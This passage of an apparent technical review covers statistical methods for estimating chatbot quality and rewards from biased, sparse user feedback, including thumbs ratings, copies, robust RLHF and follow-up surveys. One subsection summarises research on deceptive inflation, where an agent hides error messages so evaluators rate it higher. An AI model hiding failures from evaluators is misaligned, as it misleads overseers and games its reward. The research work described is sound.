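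If the same variables appear in both equations, only the assumed shape of the distribution separates satisfaction from willingness to respond. Analysts usually decide by hand which variables to leave out of the outcome equation. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) presents an algorithm that makes this choice from the data. For chatbot ratings, however, a choice that predicts well may still violate the exclusion restriction. Long conversations might make users both more willing to leave a rating and more frustrated, and the available ratings alone can't separate these effects.

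### One set of thumbs, many levels of quality

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons lead to a simpler selection model. Let q be the share of replies that satisfy the user, which is the quality we want to estimate. Let r₊ be the probability that a satisfied user responds, and r₋ the probability that a dissatisfied user does. If users always press the right button, then

share of replies with a thumbs-up = q × r₊

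share of replies with a thumbs-down = (1 − q) × r₋.

These are two equations with three unknowns. Suppose 1.6% of all replies get a thumbs-up and 2% get a thumbs-down. The raw score is 1.6/3.6, or 44%. If κ = r₋/r₊ is the response rate of dissatisfied users relative to satisfied ones, dividing the equations gives

q/(1 − q) = κ × 1.6/2 = 0.8κ.

| κ | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Quality |
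|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 5.2% | 62% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 18.0% | 89% |

Every row produces the same thumbs ratings, so collecting more of them would not reveal which row is right. If we know only that dissatisfied users are 2 to 10 times as likely to respond as satisfied users (κ between 2 and 10), then between 62% and 89% of replies are satisfactory. Some conclusions need only a lower bound on κ. Most replies are satisfactory if κ is above 1.25, but κ must be at least 5 for 80% or more to be satisfactory.

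### Prior knowledge about who responds

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses a hierarchical Bayesian model to supply the missing information. Each topic has its own values of q, r₊ and κ, which come from distributions shared across topics, so feedback on other topics helps estimate the values for a topic with little feedback. To estimate overall quality, the model weights each topic by its share of all interactions rather than its share of the feedback.

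The version with informative priors makes these assumptions about each topic before it uses any feedback:

log r₊ ~ Normal(log 0.07, 0.5)

log κ ~ Normal(log 2.5, 0.6)

The second number in each bracket is a standard deviation. The model's assumed response rate is roughly 4% to 12% for satisfied users, and roughly 1.4 to 4.6 times as high for dissatisfied users. The model makes no strong assumption about quality.

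Morandi and Viswanathan tested the model on 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored every response. They counted the 62.5% that scored at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory. They then grouped the prompts by topic and simulated thumbs feedback. In each topic, satisfied users gave feedback at a random rate between 2% and 12%, and κ was a random number between 1 and a chosen maximum. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true quality, in percentage points.

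| Maximum κ | Raw thumbs | Weighting by topic response rates | Separate response rates, weak priors | Separate response rates, informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

With informative priors, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points. The four Bayesian models without them had errors of 22 to 33 points, but that range applies only to a maximum κ of 10. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the model with informative priors was less accurate than the raw thumbs ratings, because its priors made it correct for a bias that didn't exist.

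Predictive accuracy didn't identify the best model. At a maximum κ of 10, a model that assumed equal response rates within each topic predicted the feedback almost as well as the informative model, but its estimate of quality was off by 26 points, compared with 8 for the informative model. We'd expect this when different combinations of quality and response rates produce the same thumbs feedback.

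Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times at this setting. The informative model's 95% interval contained the true quality every time, but was typically 40 points wide. The model's central estimate was too low in 45 runs. They say that narrowing the result would require more data, but that more thumbs would help only a little because the priors would still have to determine κ.

### How much the simulation helps the model

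The simulation favours the informative model in several ways. The prior for the response rate of satisfied users is centred on 7%, the average rate in the simulation. Simulated users respond only according to topic and satisfaction, as the model assumes, and they never press the wrong button. At a maximum κ of 10, they give feedback on 16.7% of interactions, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that Morandi and Viswanathan cite for real products. The clustering software left 49% of responses without a topic, and the researchers dropped them. If the same share were dropped in a real product, the estimate would describe only about half of the traffic.

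Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors for a new product from its feedback counts, with r₊ centred on twice the thumbs-up rate and κ on the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. In the example above, these centres are 3.2% and 1.25. Both imply a quality of exactly 50%, since 1.6%/3.2% = 0.5 and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Any other counts would also give 50%, because this method is equivalent to assuming that half of users are satisfied.

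They argue that the priors are wide enough to absorb this error, and that 30% to 70% is wider than the plausible range of quality for a commercial product. Yet the product in their motivating example has a raw score of 34% and an estimated true quality of 83%. If differences between topics did not contribute to that gap, κ would be about 9.5, far above the centre of 1.9 that the shortcut would give.

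The model is still useful if analysts treat its priors as sensitivity parameters. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend varying the priors' centres and distrusting a result that changes sharply. In the thumbs example, raising κ from 2.5 to 5 raises the estimated quality from 67% to 80%. A developer who reports either figure needs evidence about the behaviour of dissatisfied users, which the number of thumbs-downs can't provide.

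### Copies and the four hidden groups

Thumbs-down buttons at least record some dissatisfaction, which copies don't. ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for clicks and copies, treats a copy as the product of two hidden yes-or-no variables:

copy = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user likes the response, and action is 1 if the user is disposed to copy a response they like. These two variables define four hidden groups, and only users with both equal to 1 copy the response. Let p be the probability that a user likes a response and t the propensity to act. The last two columns show two ways to explain a copy rate of 30%.

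| Group | Likes the response | Disposed to act | Copies | Share if p = 60%, t = 50% | Share if p = 40%, t = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% | 30% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 20% | 45% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 30% | 10% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 20% | 15% |

ImplicitRM trains one neural network to estimate p from the prompt and response and another to estimate t. Each copied response contributes p × t to the likelihood (the probability that the networks give to the observed data), and each uncopied one contributes 1 − p × t. Training repeatedly uses the current estimates to calculate how likely each uncopied response is to belong to each of the three groups that don't copy, then updates both networks as if those probabilities were correct.

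With p = 60% and t = 50%, the positive and passive group makes up 30/70, or 43%, of uncopied responses. ImplicitRM therefore counts each uncopied response as 43% liked and 57% disliked. If the estimates are right, this is clearly better than treating every uncopied response as a failure.

### Testing the unbiasedness theorem

Wang and colleagues prove that if ImplicitRM's estimated group probabilities equal the true ones, its training loss is unbiased, meaning that it equals, on average, the loss from complete data on what users like. The theorem is correct, but its condition requires already knowing most of what the method is meant to learn. Anyone who knows what share of uncopied responses users like can add the copied ones and calculate p directly.

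Training on copies can't guarantee that this condition holds. Suppose the truth is p = 60% and t = 50%, but the networks currently estimate 40% and 75%. They calculate that users like 10/70, or 14%, of the uncopied responses. Adding these to the copied responses gives 30% + 70% × 14% = 40%, which is the current estimate of p. The estimates also fit the copies perfectly, so training doesn't change them, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, even though the estimate of p is 20 percentage points too low.

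The same is true of any pair of values whose product is 30%. Without further assumptions, p can be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who likes a response copies it, to 100%, if everyone likes it but only 30% copy it. The two networks could also swap roles without changing the likelihood, so the one labelled "preference" might learn the propensity to act.

A reward model needs only the right ranking, but copies don't determine that either. Suppose users copy 15% of code answers and 2.5% of explanations. Any of these explanations fits:

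| Users like | Propensity to copy code they like | Propensity to copy explanations they like |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of code, 50% of explanations | 30% | 5% |
| 30% of code, 90% of explanations | 50% | 2.8% |
| 90% of code, 10% of explanations | 16.7% | 25% |

### Why the method worked in experiments

ImplicitRM nevertheless did well in tests on copies that Wang and colleagues simulated from three datasets with known labels. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model explained.

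| Dataset | Every uncopied response treated as disliked | Best alternative | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The advantage over treating uncopied responses as disliked was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the responses they liked, and 0.10 when they copied 90%. The researchers also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward model to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Its safety score on HarmBench was 0.93, compared with 0.84 when the reward model was trained by treating uncopied responses as disliked.

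The way the researchers simulated copies helps to explain this success. According to the paper's appendix, a user always acts on a liked response and acts on half of disliked ones. Acting on a disliked response never produces a copy, so it doesn't affect the data. Random deletion then sets the share of liked responses that appear as copied. Every liked response therefore seems to have the same chance of appearing as copied, although the method is meant for cases where that chance differs between kinds of response.

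A constant propensity makes the problem much easier. If users like almost every response in some group and copy half of them, the propensity is about 50% everywhere. A copy rate of 30% in another group then means users like about 60% of those responses. A network that finds clear examples of good responses could learn the propensity from the copies alone.

Wang and colleagues offer evidence that estimating the propensity matters. When they froze the network that estimates it, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They conclude that propensities differ between responses. But R² would also fall if the true propensity were constant and the frozen network had the wrong value.

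The proof assumes that the tendency to act is unrelated to preference once the prompt and response are known, but the simulation makes users twice as likely to act on responses they like. This mismatch doesn't affect the range of 30% to 100%, which depends only on how often users copy responses they like.

### What the structure must supply

To learn preferences from real copies, a developer needs a reason to attribute some of the variation to preference and some to propensity. An exclusion restriction can help, but less than it does in Heckman's model. Suppose a randomly assigned, more prominent copy button raises the copy rate from 15% to 30% without affecting what users like. The propensity must have doubled, but it could have risen from 15% to 30%, with users liking every response, or from 50% to 100%, with users liking only 30% of them.

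Ranking responses requires a weaker assumption than estimating how many users like each one. If two responses have the same propensity, the one with twice the copy rate has twice as many users who like it. Equal propensities might be a reasonable assumption for two short code answers to the same kind of request, but much less so for a short command and a long explanation, because people can use the explanation without copying it.

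To learn the level, the developer needs an anchor, such as a group of responses whose quality is known from another source. If users copied 30% of the responses in a group, and a survey of a random sample of users found that they liked 60% of that group, the propensity for those responses would be 50%. The developer could then use that figure for other responses, as long as users copy them for the same reasons.

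## Comparing rewards and policies when many rewards fit the data

Many estimates of what users like can fit the same copies. Many rewards can also fit the same votes, even when everyone votes and nothing confounds the comparison. Training usually produces only one of these rewards, and whether that matters depends on how the developer uses it.

### The feasible set

Suppose an assistant can answer a prompt in three ways, A, B and C, with rewards between 0 and 1. (Each response has a single reward, so this example ignores the problem of averaging benefits across people.) When people compare A with B, 55% choose A, so under the Bradley–Terry model A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's. Nobody has compared C with anything.

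The feasible set contains every reward function that fits these facts. B's reward can be anything from 0 to 0.8, A's is always 0.2 higher than B's, and C's can be anything from 0 to 1. This is an identified set of whole reward functions rather than single win rates.

A developer wants to compare the policies in each of two pairs by their average reward:

| First policy | Second policy | First minus second |
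|---|---|---|
| 60% A, 10% B, 30% C | 20% A, 50% B, 30% C | exactly 0.08 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 50% B, 50% C | −0.4 to +0.5 |

In the top row, both policies give C equally often, so C's unknown reward cancels out. The first policy gives A 40 percentage points more often and B 40 points less often, so it gains 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

The policies in the bottom row, here called AB and BC, differ by half of A's reward minus half of C's. The difference is −0.4 if A's reward is 0.2 and C's is 1, and +0.5 if A's is 1 and C's is 0. More votes comparing A with B would not narrow this range.

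*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that votes determine reward differences only for the comparisons they cover. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the best-fitting reward is unique once we know the reward of one reference response. But this holds only if a chain of comparisons connects the reference to every other response, and no comparison connects C to A or B.

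Each new piece of feedback adds a constraint, and the feasible set contains only the rewards that satisfy every constraint. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum of features, and each answer rules out the weights that contradict it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines constraints from several imperfect demonstrators, each of whom may fall short of the best behaviour by a limited amount.

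### What comparisons determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether the remaining uncertainty matters. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what the developer wants to calculate from R. The data are sufficient for that use if

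f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the example, the comparison in the top row passes this test and the comparison between AB and BC fails it. The same reasoning applies across prompts. Comparisons within a prompt can't show whether all the responses to one prompt are better than all the responses to another. This limit doesn't affect a comparison of two policies on the same prompts, but it means a developer can't use the rewards to find prompts that the assistant answers badly.

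Most of the paper's results concern trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as everything an agent does during a coding task. Suppose people compare complete trajectories and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlimited votes then determine the reward, apart from steps that can never occur and changes of the form

R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, γ discounts later rewards, and Φ is a function with the same value in every starting state. Such a change moves credit between earlier and later steps but adds the same constant to every trajectory's total, so it can't change which policy is best.

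As with repeated answers from one person, votes can identify the size of a reward gap only if people sometimes choose the worse option. If everyone always prefers A to B and B to C, the rewards for A, B and C could be 1, 0.9 and 0, or 1, 0.1 and 0. Always giving B is better than giving A and C half the time each under the first set of rewards, but worse under the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, occasional mistakes would distinguish these cases. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the assumed form is wrong, the inferred gaps are wrong too, even with unlimited votes.

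A reward that is good enough in one environment may fail in another. Suppose a developer learns a reward from demonstrations instead of votes, and an expert's behaviour implies that an action is worth 0.5 on average. If the action succeeds half the time, success could be worth 1 and failure 0, or the other way round. In a new environment where the action succeeds 90% of the time, its average value is either 0.9 or 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that where the environments differ, the expected reward can take any value if rewards are unbounded and depend on the outcome. In this example, direct comparisons of success with failure would show which is worth more.

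### Measuring how much the ambiguity matters

The test above gives a yes or no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much harm the ambiguity can do. Their framework combines a feasible set with a loss L(r, x), the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. The loss depends on the intended use:

| Use | What the developer chooses | Loss if r is the true reward |
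|---|---|---|
| Deploying a policy | A policy | The best possible average reward minus the policy's |
| Comparing two policies | A number x | The distance between x and the true difference |
| Learning the reward | A reward function | Its distance from r |

They recommend the x whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest. The worst loss that remains is called the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use:

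I = min over x of [max over feasible r of L(r, x)].

Let m and M be the smallest and largest feasible differences between two policies. The best estimate of the difference is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its worst error is half the width of the range, (M − m)/2. For AB against BC, the estimate is 0.05 and the worst error is 0.45. With no votes at all, the worst error would be 0.5, so the votes on A and B barely reduce it. For the top row, the same votes give an estimate of 0.08 with no error.

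Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set (the rewards that fit the feedback) and treat it as the truth. They could then estimate a difference of +0.5 when the true difference is −0.4, an error of 0.9. When the aim is to learn the reward itself, the safest choice may lie outside the feasible set. For instance, if only two reward functions fit the feedback, the one halfway between them minimises the worst-case distance to the true reward, even though it doesn't fit the feedback.

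Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, compares two policies using demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of whole policies:

1. It estimates from sample runs how often each policy takes each action in each state. For demonstrations, it also estimates how the environment responds to actions.
2. It searches the feasible set for the rewards that make the difference between the policies smallest and largest. Both searches are convex problems, so they can't get stuck at a false optimum. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward and increasing the penalties for violated constraints.
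3. It returns the midpoint and half the width.

With high probability, the error of the estimate is at most the uninformativeness plus a chosen amount ε, and the reported uninformativeness is within ε of its true value. Halving ε takes about four times as many sample runs. The guarantee requires at least one reward that satisfies every constraint by some margin.

Human votes may not meet that condition. Rob-ReL treats a comparison as proof that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as the other, so a single mistaken vote can exclude the true reward. If two people disagree about a pair, only rewards that value both trajectories equally remain, which leaves no slack in either constraint. The paper describes extensions to other kinds of feedback, but the method also needs more data as the number of states grows, and text has an enormous number of states.

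In a small illustrative experiment, a simulated person, Alice, values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and an agent passes these items on a three-lane road. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. From six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL found that this preference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Its estimate was the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. Using an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error as large as 1.64. The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

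### Choosing between two policies

An estimate of 0.05 with a possible error of 0.45 isn't enough to decide whether to deploy AB or BC. A developer also needs a decision rule, and different reasonable rules lead to different choices.

One rule is to choose the policy with the best worst case. AB's average reward is at least 0.1, while BC's could be 0, so this rule selects AB.

Minimax regret minimizes the largest possible loss relative to the better of the two policies. Suppose the developer gives AB to a share p of users and BC to the rest. If AB is better, the regret is at most (1 − p) × 0.5. If BC is better, it is at most p × 0.4. The larger of these limits is smallest when they are equal, at p = 5/9, where the regret is at most about 0.22. Giving everyone AB would risk a regret of 0.4.

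A Bayesian instead assigns probabilities to the feasible rewards. If B's reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and C's anywhere from 0 to 1, the average rewards of A and C are 0.6 and 0.5, so AB is better than BC by 0.05 on average. If the developer expects C's reward to be 0.7 rather than 0.5, BC is better by 0.05.

| Rule | Share of users who get AB | Largest regret | Average regret under the uniform prior |
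|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 100% | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Minimax regret | 56% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Uniform prior | 100% | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Prior that expects 0.7 for C | 0% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Choosing the policy with the best worst case is appealing when a very low reward would mean serious harm. However, the choice depends on how the developer measures value. If BC is already in use and the developer counts gains over BC, keeping it guarantees a gain of 0, while switching to AB could lose 0.4, so the rule selects BC. If AB is in use and gains are counted over AB, the rule selects AB. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove more generally that, under mild conditions, keeping the status quo regardless of the data has the best worst case.

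Minimax regret avoids this problem because it depends only on differences between the policies. But the policy it selects can change when the developer considers more policies. If always giving C is also an option, the minimax regret choice is an even split between AB and always giving C, with a largest regret of 0.45. Randomising may also be hard to justify to users, though a chatbot already does it whenever it samples a response.

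The 5/9 share is the unique answer if the developer knows the range exactly. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that with noisy data and a wide range, infinitely many rules can achieve the same smallest worst-case regret, and that some of these rules lead to different decisions from the same data. They suggest using the rule that randomises least often. When the range is narrow relative to the sampling error, simply choosing the apparent winner can be optimal.

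Both worst-case rules can give weight to implausible cases. A regret of 0.4 from choosing AB requires C to be perfect, B to be worthless and A to be only slightly better than B. Opocher (2026), reviewing these methods in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, notes the same weakness and suggests recalculating the worst case over only the possibilities that remain after seeing the data. That wouldn't help here, because the votes don't rule out the case above.

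The Bayesian approach can account for how plausible each case is, and it always gives an answer. But votes on A and B provide no information about C unless the prior links them. In this example, AB ranks higher if the expected reward for C is 0.59, and BC ranks higher if it is 0.61, however many people vote on A and B. Even the uniform prior isn't neutral. It gives A a higher average than C only because A must be 0.2 above B, and B can't be below 0.

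Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in their setting, no rule is dominated, meaning that no alternative to it does at least as well in every case and better in some. The developer therefore can't avoid this choice by discarding dominated rules. If the developer has evidence about C, such as ratings of similar answers, a prior seems the best way to use it. Without such evidence, minimax regret is a better default for a chatbot, because splitting users between two policies is easy.

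### When evaluators see only part of what happened

People who rate a chatbot's answer often haven't seen the web pages it read or the commands it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the effects of training on such ratings. In its model, an evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened and prefers the option that seems better on average under that belief. Standard training then rewards behaviour for how good it looks to the evaluator.

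One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth 0.2, a hidden failure 0 and not attempting the installation 0.5. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If evaluators think there is a 10% chance that it conceals a failure, they value it at 0.45, so training favours hiding errors over showing them. Training favours showing errors only when evaluators put that chance above 60%.

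Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better because evaluators overestimate it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, where the policy sacrifices real value to stop evaluators from underestimating it. To show that an installation worked, for example, an agent might fill the log with details nobody wants. Lang and colleagues prove that if the observations depend only on what happened, without randomness, at least one of these problems must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't the best one and the best one doesn't look best.

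Modelling the evaluators' beliefs helps, but it may not identify the reward. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. Suppose evaluators consider both equally likely and value what they see at 0.8. The reward could be 0.8 in both cases, or 1 with messages off and 0.6 with them on, or the reverse. Lazzati and Metelli's method would estimate the difference between the two cases as 0, with a worst-case error of 0.4. The detailed-logs example has no such ambiguity, because only one assignment of rewards to individual states would produce the same choices, apart from adding a constant to every total.

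Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that used the evaluators' true beliefs found it in three simulations, but in one of these the feedback was still ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute that result to luck. A real developer would have to estimate the evaluators' beliefs. If the feedback is unambiguous, small errors in the estimates cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

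### Training against many rewards at once

Language models have too many possible responses for a developer to list every feasible reward. Two methods from 2026 instead start from an estimate and protect the policy against anything within a certain distance of it.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies minimax regret to a learned reward. Its method, DRRO, assumes that the reward model's errors on the responses to a prompt add up to at most δ. Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and δ is 0.5. Always giving the first response could cause a regret of 0.4, because the second response's true reward might be 1. DRRO gives the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%, which reduces the largest possible regret to 0.24.

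Maximising the worst-case reward instead would choose each of the two responses half the time. If the reward model ranks responses correctly, this is more cautious than necessary, and DRRO's average true reward is provably at least as high as that of the worst-case approach.

In practice, DRRO adds a bonus during training to responses that have a high learned reward but a low probability under the current policy. A "soft" version spreads the bonus over several responses, while a "hard" version gives it to one. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and measured its improvement with a separate, larger reward model:

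| Method | Highest improvement during training |
|---|---|
| DRRO, soft version with a growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 1.27 |
| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 |
| DRRO, hard version | 1.17 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The result supports using regret instead of the worst-case reward, but only the soft version beat the standard methods. The scores come from a reward model rather than people. The procedure also uses a stronger reward model to set the initial δ and tune other settings, which is harder when the only evidence is a biased set of votes.

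Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, work directly with win rates, so they don't need the Bradley–Terry formula. They look for a policy that wins as often as possible against the strongest opponent when the true win rates are the least favourable ones allowed. For each pair of responses, they measure how far the true win rate p is from the estimate p* with

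p log(p/p*) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p*)),

and they limit the total over all pairs to ρ.

In simulations with 60 prompts, the method improved the worst-case result on every prompt when the training and test values of ρ were the same. The gain was 0.031 at ρ = 0.2. But an overly cautious policy, trained at ρ = 0.4, did worse than the ordinary method on every prompt when the test value was 0.05.

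The robust method was also used to train a language model to summarise posts. Three other language models compared its summaries with those of the ordinary method, and the table shows how often each judge preferred the robust version.

| ρ in training | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The robust version won in five of six cases, but the better value of ρ depended on the judge. A developer who doesn't know how future users will differ from past voters couldn't have chosen that value in advance. The paper's guarantees don't cover this experiment, because they assume a short list of possible responses.

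### Where the size of the set comes from

A worst-case guarantee holds only if the truth lies inside the set. Some sets, such as the worst-case bounds for missing votes, follow from a stated failure of an assumption. A limit on hidden confounding, such as Λ, also has a meaning that people can debate. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that ρ could come from a standard formula for sampling error. This would cover chance variation in the votes but not bias in who votes.

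Developers choose or tune the size of other sets. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, adapt direct preference optimisation so that the true probability of preferring a response can differ from its estimate q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ is set in advance. This weakens the training signal most when people are almost evenly split. The researchers prefer this approach to methods that assume a known rate of mislabelled votes, because that assumption may be unrealistic. But ρ is not directly tied to any particular problem with the data.

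In the earlier example, where 57% of voters chose A, the win rate could be anywhere from 34.2% to 74.2%, depending on the missing votes. Kim and colleagues' formula with ρ = 0.1 gives a range of 41.3% to 72.7%, which leaves out possible values at both ends. Raising ρ to about 0.21 extends the range down to 34.2%, but also up to 79.8%, a win rate that is impossible given the recorded votes.

A limit shared across many pairs can be even further from the shift that missing votes could cause. Under Ahmed and colleagues' measure, moving one pair's win rate from 57% to 34.2% uses about 0.105 of the shared limit, ρ. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so if missing votes affected every pair this much, ρ would have to be about 2.9. In a test with eight responses per prompt, Ahmed and colleagues trained with values of ρ from 0.01 to 0.15. They varied the mix of three simulated groups of annotators, and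 small values worked well for that.

Tuned sets can still improve a policy by discouraging overconfidence. But if a developer tunes ρ on votes with the same bias as the training data, a value close to zero may score best, because the biased estimate predicts those votes well.

The range of win rates consistent with the missing votes can be used directly to make a decision. If A's win rate is between 34.2% and 74.2%, the minimax-regret rule is to give A to about 60% of users and B to the rest. At worst, the share of users who get the answer they prefer is 19 percentage points lower than if everyone had received the more popular answer. If a follow-up survey of non-voters narrows the range to between 50.2% and 58.2%, all three decision rules select A.

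## Collecting data to narrow the range, and reporting the result

A survey of non-voters replaces an assumption with data. Other kinds of extra data can do the same for other assumptions.

| Extra data | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of responses | Whether users' tastes influenced which responses they saw | Who visits and who votes |
| Logged display probabilities | How to correct for showing some responses more often | Responses with no chance of appearing |
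| User identifiers | How many people cast the votes, and how consistent each person is | The tastes of people who never vote |
| Follow-up of randomly chosen non-voters | What silent users prefer | The tastes of people who ignore the follow-up too |

Display probabilities matter most when a site's choice of responses depends on the prompt. Suppose a site compares A with B on 80% of programming prompts and 20% of casual chats, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. If everyone votes and A wins 65% of the programming comparisons and 41% of the chats, A's recorded win rate is 60%. Dividing each vote by the probability of showing the pair for that kind of prompt gives the correct 53%.

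Without a log, analysts have to estimate these probabilities. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 public votes from Arena and used each pair's share of the votes as the estimate. This corrects for pairs that are too common overall, but not for pairs that appear mostly with one kind of prompt.

Moondra and colleagues treated every vote as coming from a different user because the votes have no voter identifiers, although one person may have cast many. Identifiers would allow more accurate confidence intervals.

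A record of comparisons that ended without a vote would be even more basic, because analysts can't calculate the worst-case bounds without it.

### Following up silent users

In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed sending everyone a cheap questionnaire and then interviewing a random sample of the people who didn't reply. In the main example, 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons produced votes, and 57% of the votes favoured A. Suppose the developer picks 400 of the 4,000 non-voters at random, all of them answer, and 45% prefer A. A's estimated win rate is then

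0.6 × 57% + 0.4 × 45% = 52.2%.

The variance of this estimate is

0.6 × 0.57 × 0.43 / 10,000 + 0.4² × 0.45 × 0.55 / 400 + 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.57 − 0.45)² / 10,000 ≈ 0.000114.

The three terms reflect chance variation in the votes, the follow-up answers and the voting rate. The standard error is 1.07 points, so the 95% interval runs from 50.1% to 54.3%. The follow-up answers contribute 87% of the variance. Following up 800 people instead of 400 would cut the margin of error from 2.1 points to 1.6, while doubling the number of comparisons would cut it only to 2.0.

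The follow-up also tests assumptions about non-voters. Among them, 45% preferred A, well below the 57% among voters, so the two groups don't have the same tastes overall. But three quarters of the non-voters were in casual chat, where A is less popular. If non-voters resembled voters within each topic, 47% of them would prefer A. The follow-up's margin of error is about 5 points, so the observed 45% is compatible with that assumption.

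Random selection is essential. If the developer had emailed all 4,000 non-voters and received the same 400 answers, the preferences of the other 3,600 would still be unknown, and A's win rate could be anywhere from 36% to 72%.

Some people will also ignore a follow-up. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) applies worst-case bounds only to these people. The width of the range is the share of people who didn't vote times the share of the follow-up sample who don't answer. If 100 of the 400 don't answer, the width is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 points. If 45% of the other 300 prefer A, A's win rate is between 47.7% and 57.7%. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to 46.0–59.4%.

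Coppock and colleagues tried this in an online experiment on how a news article affected perceptions of political polarisation. Of 1,980 participants, 536 didn't complete the second survey. The researchers offered a random 100 of them $4 instead of the original $1, and 72 answered. On a scale from 0 to 6, the range for the article's effect shrank from [−1.54, 1.71] to [−0.34, 0.57].

A follow-up can get a high response rate even when the first survey got a low one. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey that only 27% of people answered in one state and 39% in another. Over 90% of 1,300 non-respondents then answered a follow-up that used payments and a shorter questionnaire. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey saved money by telephoning only a random subsample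 of non-respondents.

The method assumes that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given originally, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. A payment, a delay or a new question format could change their answers. In the example where all 400 answer, A would lose its majority if the follow-up had inflated A's support among non-voters by more than 5.5 points. Showing both responses again with the original buttons should reduce this risk. An anonymous site can't contact people who have left, so it would have to select comparisons at random and offer a reward for voting while the visitor is still on the page.

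*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) suggests that medical researchers could recover some missing outcomes by reading patients' charts. Chat logs are less useful for recovering missing preferences, because they may not show which of two responses the user preferred.

The developer can give non-voters different chances of selection, as long as it sets and records those chances. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose them to make the final estimate as precise as possible. On LMArena votes, this design matched the precision of uniform random selection with 37% to 48% fewer labels. However, it assumes that every selected record gets a label, so it doesn't solve the problem of people who refuse to answer.

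### Finding the votes that decide a ranking

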